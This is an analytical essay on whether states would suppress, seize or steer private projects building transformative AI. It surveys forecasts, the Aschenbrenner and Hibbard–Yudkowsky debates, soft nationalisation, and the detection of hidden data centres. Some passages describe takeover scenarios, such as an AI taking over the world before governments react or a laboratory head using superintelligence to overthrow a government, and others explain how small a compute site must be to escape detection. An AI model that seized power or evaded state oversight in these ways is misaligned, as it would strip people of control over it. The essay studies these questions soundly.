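# Would governments or militaries stop a private group from building transformative AI?

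## What exactly is being predicted?

People who discuss whether a government or its military would stop a private group from building transformative AI tend to hold firm views. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, mentions many people in AI safety who are certain that government will not intervene in time to matter, and others who are equally certain that it will. Some of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about how states behave. Some may come from the wording, since two people who both say "the government would step in" can have different technologies, interventions or builders in mind.

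### The technology

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and the distribution of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence means AI that is far better at nearly all of it than the best humans. Both would almost certainly be transformative. A narrower system could be transformative too. For example, an AI that could break into most of the world's military networks would upset the balance of power even if it were poor at other intellectual work.

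In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law permits, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in American law, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A program that recommends films would seem to meet this definition. Scientists reserve "superintelligence" for AI that outdoes humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. An official American statement about "Super Intelligence" is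 therefore poor evidence of how the government would treat superintelligence in the scientists' sense.

### Suppressing, seizing and steering

A state suppresses a private project when it stops the project or keeps its product out of use against the builder's will. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would do this, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal body had rules and model reviews in place. A new agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, and offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors count any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks as superintelligent, so the ban would apply from about the level of AGI. The bill remains a proposal.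 Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

Seizing a project means taking ownership or command of it so that the work continues under the state. Nationalisation is the legal form of seizure, though a government might get much the same result without it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) outlines one route, in which the executive branch uses the Defense Production Act to gather AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the executive branch compel companies to accept defence contracts.

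A state steers a project when it influences the work through contracts, licences, testing, shares or pressure, without stopping or owning it. In the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, for example, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The accord that technology executives signed at the White House that September is also steering. It is voluntary, and its terms include internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and independent board committees, according to Indian Defense News.

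Many people who say that the government would step in expect it to seize or steer AI development, in which case somebody would still build the AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that the US government would draw the leading laboratories into a project of its own. In March 2026, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir warned that technology firms that take away white-collar jobs and also antagonise the military will get their technology nationalised (quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Cassel reported in *Sam Altman wonders*, and called a close partnership between governments and AI companies very important. Others expect less government involvement. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*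 argues that armies came to depend on electricity, steel and computing while the government remained only a customer.

Loose use of the word "nationalise" adds to the confusion. Fortune (2026), citing sources who had spoken to the news outlet NOTUS, reported that American officials had held preliminary talks with AI executives about the government acquiring some shares. A month later, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked government stakes in companies as nationalisation. Owning some of a company's shares gives the state a say in its affairs, but unless the stake also brings control, the state is steering the company rather than nationalising it.

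The same act can also seize one private project and suppress others. The Defense Production Act lets the President control the distribution of materials and services as well as impose contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* argues that a government that used this power to monopolise computing resources could create a de facto ban on training frontier models anywhere else. It would then have suppressed every rival of the laboratory it had seized for its own project. The LessWrong post similarly argues that governments will probably pursue AGI and will want to prevent others from doing so. A forecast of suppression therefore needs to specify which private builder the state would stop.

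### The two builders

The older arguments concern a private team of perhaps a few dozen people, working without state direction and with little money or publicity. In the early 2000s, critics had in mind the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to design AI that would be "friendly", or reliably good for humans, and he had little faith in regulation. In a mailing-list exchange preserved in Hibbard's *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, and wrote that nobody had yet done so.

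His opponent in that exchange was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Three years later, on 10 May 2006, Hibbard complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that the coming Singularity Summit had no speaker in favour of regulating AI. He wrote that SIAI appeared to intend to create AI first and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react", which he thought very unlikely to happen. That afternoon, after a correspondent suggested sending questions to the conference, he sent *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). He asked whether Yudkowsky intended SIAI to build AI before any other organisation, and the AI to take over the world before governments could react. If not, Hibbard asked, how would anyone enforce Yudkowsky's design except through government action?

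The question shows that by 2006 people were already discussing the idea that a private group might exploit the slowness of governments. But it is a critic's reading of Yudkowsky and does not establish that the institute had such a plan.

Whether a small group could get that far is a separate dispute. The economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in a series of 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in private, uses the better tools to improve them again, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools could help build better computer tools, but he lost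 most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference to cumulative advantage and to "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. He also named a factor that he said others often focus on, an outside force that limits how much power anyone can gain. Its success would depend on how well it monitored the competitors and how effectively and quickly it enforced the limits. A government is the obvious candidate for that role.

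The other builder is the frontier company, one of the few firms that train the most capable AI models. Hibbard predicted in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. So far he has been right. Frontier companies spend billions of dollars, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the White House gathering of September 2026 that the computing boom was the largest infrastructure build-out in human history. The companies are also highly conspicuous. Their executives lunch with the President, and one of them, Anthropic, named "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware.

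An argument that works for one of these builders can fail for the other. The claim that officials would not notice until it was too late has some force for a few dozen people who need little hardware, but almost none for a company whose chief executive signs accords at the White House. Even a famous company, though, can keep a particular model secret for a while. The claim that AI firms have too much money and too many allies in Washington for anyone to stop them is plausible for a frontier company but irrelevant to a small group, which has neither.

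A state's leverage also depends on how much computing power a developer needs. A state that controls the supply of chips can cut off a company that trains its models in huge data centres, but this is much less effective against a team whose method needs little computing power to train or run a model. The LessWrong post concedes that governments would find it harder to limit the spread of AGI if it were developed this way. The state may also lose a supplier if it stops a frontier company, but not if it stops a group that no agency has heard of.

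Two people may seem to disagree only because they are picturing different groups. One pictures a frontier company and says "they would never be allowed to finish," while the other pictures an obscure team and says "nobody would notice."

### Five conditions and their arithmetic

For a state to suppress a private project, five conditions must all hold:

1. The state notices the project.
2. It understands the stakes in time to act.
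3. It prefers stopping the project to using it.
4. Private interests do not hold it back.
5. It has the legal and practical power to stop the project.

Steering requires less than suppression, since officials can request early access to a model with only a vague idea of what it might become. Seizure, like suppression, requires the state to notice the project, understand it and have the power to act, but the state must want the project to continue rather than stop.

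Since all five must hold, the chance of suppression is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list. With A₁ to A₅ for the conditions in order, and a vertical bar for "given",

The probability of suppression is the probability that conditions A₁ through A₅ all hold, which is the product of each condition's probability given the ones before it: P(suppression) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃) × P(A₅ | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄).

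The formula slightly overstates the probability of suppression, because a state might not act even if all five conditions hold. If each factor is 0.8, every step is likely, but the probability of suppression is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. To reach even odds, each factor would have to be about 0.87. A single unlikely step also makes suppression unlikely, even if the others are almost certain. For example, four factors of 0.99 and one of 0.2 give 0.19. These numbers, and those that follow, are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

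Multiplying these probabilities is correct when each one takes the earlier conditions as given, but people seldom estimate that way. They estimate separately how likely the state is to notice, how likely officials are to understand, and how likely the law is to suffice, then multiply the answers. That is valid only if the conditions are independent, and they could easily share a cause. A warning event, a visible incident that convinces officials that a technology is dangerous or decisive, might send agencies looking for similar projects and silence the lobbyists in the same month. It might also lead governments to create the missing legal powers. The LessWrong post describes governments as historically quite willing to create new laws when they feel they are in an unprecedented crisis.

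A small model shows how much correlation between the conditions can matter. Suppose a warning event has a probability of 0.75, and each of the five conditions has a probability of 0.95 if the event happens and 0.35 if it does not. Each condition then has an overall probability of 0.8, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. Multiplying the five overall probabilities as if the conditions were independent gives 0.33. But if they are independent only given whether the event occurs, the chance that all five hold is 0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵, or about 0.58. In the extreme case where the five conditions either all hold or all fail, the chance is 0.8.

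Dependence between the factors can also lower the figure. Officials who come to understand that an AI would decide the balance of power may therefore want to own it. If the probability that they prefer stopping the project drops from 0.8 to 0.3 once they grasp the stakes, and the other four factors stay at 0.8, the chance of suppression falls to about 0.12. Much would then depend on what officials learned from a warning event. An accident that made the technology look uncontrollable would push them towards a ban, while a demonstration of its military value could push them towards seizing the project.

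## Why do people expect the state to step in?

People who expect the state to intervene argue that part of a state's job is to guard its monopoly on force, so it treats a technology that could break that monopoly as a security matter. It funds agencies to notice such technologies, and a warning event prompts them to act. They also argue that if no private firm can protect the technology from foreign spies, the state has to get involved even when it trusts the firm.

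The philosopher Nick Bostrom made part of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon. If prestigious scientists came to think it had a substantial chance of arriving soon, he expected the major agencies to start monitoring the people who worked on it. A government could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. If political elites also came to take the technology's dangers seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. Carrigan (2023) quotes the passage at length in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* and finds it politically naive, above all because it assumes that technology firms are not already closely tied to the national security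 apparatus.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued most forcefully that the state will step in, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and called it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. In his scenario, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location. He thinks the project would be a good idea, but says he is mainly predicting it rather than advocating it.

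### The monopoly on force

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. On this definition, a company with an AI that could defeat the army would threaten the state's existence, whatever the company intended.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He also finds it quite plausible that the head of a private laboratory could use it to overthrow the US government. Coups normally need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, but Aschenbrenner points out that by then AI would have replaced most of the laboratory's employees, so its head would not need their help.

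Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear weapons. Private companies make components for them, but the government never lets a company possess a fully assembled weapon. To check the government's power over these weapons, Americans rely on a single chain of command, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, and nobody proposes to balance that power with private arsenals. He expects officials in Washington to see superintelligence the same way once they regard it as a principal matter of national security.

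This argument holds only if officials believe that AI could overpower the state. If they believe only that it is very useful to armies, they can buy it, as they buy fighter aircraft. Even officials who believe it could overpower the state might not suppress it. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over the technology and build it faster.

### Who would notice, and what would move them

In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that politicians could well miss the implications of AGI until it is too late, since people are "stunningly foolish" outside their own expertise. But he does not believe that people who work in national security could collectively miss them, because their job is to look for shifts in the balance of power. If a few of them understood, they could alert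 the rest of the government.

Others who think that the military might intervene ahead of time explain why it has not acted yet. They argue that officials reasonably treat talk of AGI as marketing, because they spend their working lives among people who try to manipulate them with invented threats. Narrow AI visibly helps these officials, for example by guiding missiles through areas where the enemy jams communications, while AGI does not seem to exist anywhere. But if general intelligence began to look possible, the same suspicious officials might come to fear a software failure in systems they cannot do without. They have skilled hackers and could use them to slow AI projects down. If this argument is right, officials will do little before the evidence is visible and a great deal afterwards. That makes it hard to test in advance, since years of official indifference would be expected whether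 it is right or wrong.

Aschenbrenner says officials could change their minds if, for example, an AI helped novices to make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself, or if they discovered that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories. He expects a late, crude and dramatic response, like the one to COVID-19.

Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb shows how late a government response can be. In 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, the US government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money, and had to wait months for it. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December, more than two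 years after Einstein's letter. In Aschenbrenner's timetable, superintelligence arrives two or three years after the government project starts, so a delay that long could leave the government with little to take over.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) lists four developments that could push Washington towards harder control. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold, for example in cyber operations or biology. The article counts Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, as an early case. Regulators might also learn of a major training run too late, the military might come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access to them, or a rival such as China might make a breakthrough. Only some of these developments would give officials a reason to stop a project. A military that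 depends on a company's model wants more access to it, and a government that fears a Chinese breakthrough wants its own companies to go faster.

### Foreign spies

Aschenbrenner considers security alone a sufficient reason for a government AI project. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model, although running it takes a lot of computing power. By comparison, a spy who stole the design of an atomic bomb in the 1940s still needed a country with reactors, uranium and thousands of engineers to build one. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand Chinese intelligence if stealing the weights became its first priority, and he argues that private laboratories "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence" to the Chinese Communist Party. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant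 monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks only a government can provide some of these measures.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly argues that the laboratories are unable, "for cultural and economic reasons", to adopt the security the technology needs. It recommends a new data centre with security built in from the start, tied to a counterintelligence effort that would disrupt similar projects abroad.

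Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, draws the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded in February 2026, he points out that the Soviet Union obtained the design, including the trigger mechanism, part for part, despite the secrecy. If he is right, a government project might leak too. But officials may prefer guarding a project themselves to relying on a start-up to guard it, even if neither is safe.

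The espionage argument applies best to a frontier company, which foreign intelligence services already know about. It is also a stronger argument for guarding a company than for owning it. A government can vet a company's staff and post soldiers at its gates without taking ownership, as it does with weapons contractors.

### Pressure without a takeover

Herd thinks governments could intervene without a new Manhattan Project or a formal nationalisation. He agrees with sceptics of state intervention that both are unlikely, but in his view it would take only "a couple of guys with guns" arriving at the company to tell its managers that the government wants a part in all consequential decisions. If the company fled abroad, it would face armed men from another government instead. Herd believes existing security laws would be enough, and that if they were not, Congress would change them faster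 than it had ever passed a bipartisan law.

One reader replied that the balance of power between states and technology firms may already have shifted, because politicians know that these firms influence what voters read about them. The reader added that officials would have to prepare a takeover in secret while the companies ran the services that carry officials' messages. Herd answered that this might be true of Google and Meta, but that OpenAI and Anthropic do not control media. He also denied that the government would need to prepare any new law in secret. His confidence about the law warrants some caution, since he says he is not a legal expert and consulted GPT-4o.

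A more detailed version of this view is called soft nationalisation. The government gains control of frontier companies gradually, adding measures as its security worries grow. It might first require reports on large training runs, then station officials inside the laboratories, approve their customers, demand seats on their boards and finally require permission before training begins. Full ownership would be a last resort. Nationalising a company such as Google would be legally and financially daunting, and Google has built its AI research into the rest of its business. Policymakers also tend to believe that private competition gave the United States its lead. People who hold this view do not expect the government to slow frontier AI as a whole unless China and other rivals agree to do the same, because the government wants to keep that lead. They expect the state to steer private AI, so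 their forecast gives little support to the idea that it would stop private AI altogether.

A Cairo Review article predicts that the United States will follow such a path and describes three stages before outright nationalisation. The government first uses testing and reporting to see what the companies are doing. It then attaches conditions to training runs and releases, and later brings the companies' work into classified programmes and directs part of their capacity. The article said in June 2026 that soft nationalisation was already under way.

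Aschenbrenner's forecast is closer to soft nationalisation than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. He writes that his project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization" and expects "a more suave orchestration". The laboratories might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the large cloud computing companies. The main difference is that he expects the laboratories to merge into a single effort, while soft nationalisation could leave them as separate competitors.

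### What insiders have said

In late 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered what seemed to be direct evidence of the government's intentions. He had met Biden administration officials that May and came away "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). On Joe Rogan's podcast, transcribed in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he described their plan as "full government control" of a small number of large companies and said they told him not even to start startups. In a later retelling quoted by Mind Matters, he put the number of companies at two or three. He said that when he and his colleagues asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, which is mathematics and code on the internet, the officials replied that the government had classified entire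 areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for mathematics or AI if necessary.

Horowitz tells much the same story. He remembers arguing that restricting AI models meant outlawing mathematics. He says a White House official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and cited the nuclear physics of the 1940s.

If these accounts are accurate, officials were prepared to steer a few large companies and suppress everyone else, including the small private groups that concerned Hibbard and Yudkowsky. But the accounts warrant caution. Both men invest in start-ups, and Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump's campaign, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Neither names the officials in these accounts, so their memories are hard to check against anyone else's. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's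 description of the meetings. The administration's public measures were also much milder. Its 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results and information about large computing clusters with the government, but did not limit the number of companies.

In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's account, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. Sacks belonged to the rival administration and was attacking former Biden officials at the time, so his endorsement adds little support to the account. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* has since made a similar charge against the Trump administration, accusing it of shutting down AI after winning the support of investors who said they wanted to protect it.

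Company heads spoke more openly about nationalisation in 2026. Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project. He had thought about nationalisation, he said, but "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism reported. The warning from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was a conditional prediction. Elon Musk replied "Good point". Karp's company sells software to the military, so he benefits if other firms heed the warning. Neither Altman nor Karp has inside knowledge of what a government would decide, but their remarks show that people who run such companies regard nationalisation as a real possibility.

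### Why electricity stayed private

Critics of Aschenbrenner can accept that AGI will come soon and will be essential to military power, and still reject his conclusion that the state will take it over. A technology can be powerful and vital to war without the state taking it over. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, as do the factories that make them, yet electricity stayed mostly private, as did explosives, steel, computing and the internet.

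The critics also argue that the government did not need to control the whole supply chain, because it can keep only the last few steps secret and leave most of the rest open. A stealth bomber requires electricity and jet engines, but a foreign power that has both still cannot build the bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the chain. An AI model might be more like electricity, if it becomes useful to an army only after specialists connect it to secret data, weapons and tools. The state would then protect those additions and buy the model on the open market.

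One reason is that AI development has an early step worth controlling. A frontier model may require a cluster of chips that costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas electricity had no single bottleneck that a government could deny to its rivals. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids the cost of training, and if the model is a real AGI, it could do much of the specialist work needed to turn it into a weapon.

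The stronger reason to expect the state to step in is that superintelligence could threaten its monopoly on force. If an electricity company refused to supply the army, soldiers would soon occupy its power stations, and its electricity would not help it resist them. The same was true of steelmakers and computer manufacturers. A company that alone had superintelligence might be able to resist, because its product could plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a similar argument after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to The a16z Show's summary, he argued that if AI is as powerful as its builders claim, "the people with guns" will want a say in it.

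This answer works only if one company pulls well ahead. If five companies have similarly strong models and the government can use all of them, no company is more powerful than the state, and the comparison with electricity becomes much more convincing again. The answer also fails if AI improves so gradually that the military can adopt each advance before the next.

History offers a rough check on the inference from importance to state control. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), a forecasting study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined 35 past American innovations in five overlapping categories. It asked whether the government had both decided when development started and stopped and acquired the result:

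| Category | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI breakthroughs | 23% |

The government often leads when a project is enormously expensive or difficult, and less often when the technology has many commercial uses. Frontier AI fits every row of the table, so whether to expect the government to lead depends on which of these features matters most. A government can also lead a development by paying for it from the start, as it might with a new computer, so the figures don't measure how often the state took a project away from a private builder.

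### What forecasters expect

In the same study, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered a scenario in which an AI able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion during the three-hour workshop changed the participants' estimates very little.

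They also divided the 34% among the forms of such a project. They gave 14% to a consortium of laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory that does the whole job, 4% to nationalising a company midway through the work, and 3% to legally compelling a company. The two openly coercive routes, nationalisation and compulsion, account for only 7 of the 34 points. Participants thought the government would prefer gentler methods, which let it draw on private talent. Those who expected government leadership cited competition with China and the state's record of driving ambitious technology. Reasons for doubt included tight budgets, a political preference for markets, and the possibility that AI would pass the threshold too quickly and undramatically for the government to react in time.

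At the end of 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 12% chance that the first AGI's developers would belong to a nationalised organisation (*Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*). In November 2025, 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance of "yes" on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029* (2025). On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at 23% in September 2025, though very few people had traded in it.

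Another Manifold market, *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* (2023), gives much higher odds, which rose from 42% in January 2025 to 65% in June 2026, with 39 forecasters. Part of the rise may reflect the government's clash with Anthropic and its discussions about owning shares in AI companies. But some bettors may have counted such shareholdings as nationalization. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* excludes a relationship that merely resembles the one between the government and its military contractors. Aschenbrenner's project could take that form, so his forecast could come true without counting as nationalization in this market.

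By early October 2026 the project that Aschenbrenner described did not exist. The laboratories had not merged, their researchers had not moved to a secure site, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. In June The Cairo Review judged that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization". That month, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026), Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, while Sacks, who had left his post by then, warned against nationalisation. In July Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) described a possible offer from OpenAI itself. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put the stake's worth at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation, and added that Altman wanted every leading American developer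 to contribute the same share to a public fund. A holding of that size would be a form of steering. Nationalisation was still only a proposal in August, when Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued for it in the Guardian in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Some early signs fit his account. For example, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as a sign of contingency planning. Other signs fit poorly, such as the June executive order, which requires no licence. The forecast will also be hard to score because "some form of government AGI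 project" could cover a few large defence contracts, which many sceptics expect too. A merged national laboratory would be a much more impressive success for the forecast.

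## Would a government notice the project in time?

A government can't stop a project it doesn't know about. It may also know that a group exists and works on advanced AI without knowing how capable the group's latest model is. A frontier company can hide only its latest model's capabilities, while a small group might also hide its existence or its work on advanced AI.

### What gives a large project away

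Electricity use is probably the hardest thing to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 is second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

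Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, finds data centres without any official powers. Its staff start from company announcements, news and social media, then study satellite pictures and permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* says they also use local legal documents. If Epoch's staff don't know which chips a building holds, they estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* cites cars parked at the doors and blurs of colour over the spinning fans as strong evidence that two buildings at Meta's $5 billion Eagle Mountain site are running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies.

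Developers are building all this because training takes so much calculation, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of measurement, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW of power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

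Chips can also be traced. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. The tracing has gaps, since smugglers have moved chips into China despite American export controls. Much of what Epoch AI knows about this smuggling comes from public indictments, which appear after the chips have moved.

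A government might also notice the project through its researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. An intelligence agency could keep track of a group that size, and would probably notice if some of its best-known members stopped publishing and moved to the same town. Researchers also talk about their work, and a government can pay them to report a project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

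### How small a data centre has to be to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory studied how well governments that had agreed to limit AI could find hidden data centres violating the agreement. They concluded that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, drawing about 10 MW, is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it. Detection quickly gets much harder below that size.

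| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, on a building too small to need them |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The main clue is unusually heavy cooling for the building's size. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips doesn't stand out this way. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, whereas a site that draws 0.1 MW is hidden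 among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, in which a program classified satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses can't establish a lower limit, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. But a builder who tries to hide can do better than the table suggests. They can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for, which roughly caps the size of the largest hidden cluster.

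Hiding a project on that scale is mostly an option for states. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a navy might power a secret data centre without drawing on the grid. A private group has no reactor, so it would have to buy power from a utility or burn fuel on site. It would also need to find the money for tens of thousands of chips without attracting attention.

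These studies also assume that governments are looking. In the agreements they examine, states register chips, inspect buildings and interview researchers. Without such an agreement, the owner of 1,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse has usually broken no law, and a passing official would have no reason to inspect the building.

The New Carlisle site can draw about a hundred times as much power as the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect. A private group therefore has a chance of staying hidden only if it needs far less compute than a frontier company.

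### How fast the need for compute falls

Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, because their algorithms and training data improve. Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times the compute a small group can get. Running 30 H100s for a year would perform roughly a thousandth of the calculation in the 100,000-chip example, and the chips would fit in a few racks. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year while the group's supply stays the same, the group would have enough after ln(1,000) / ln(r) years.

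| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 |

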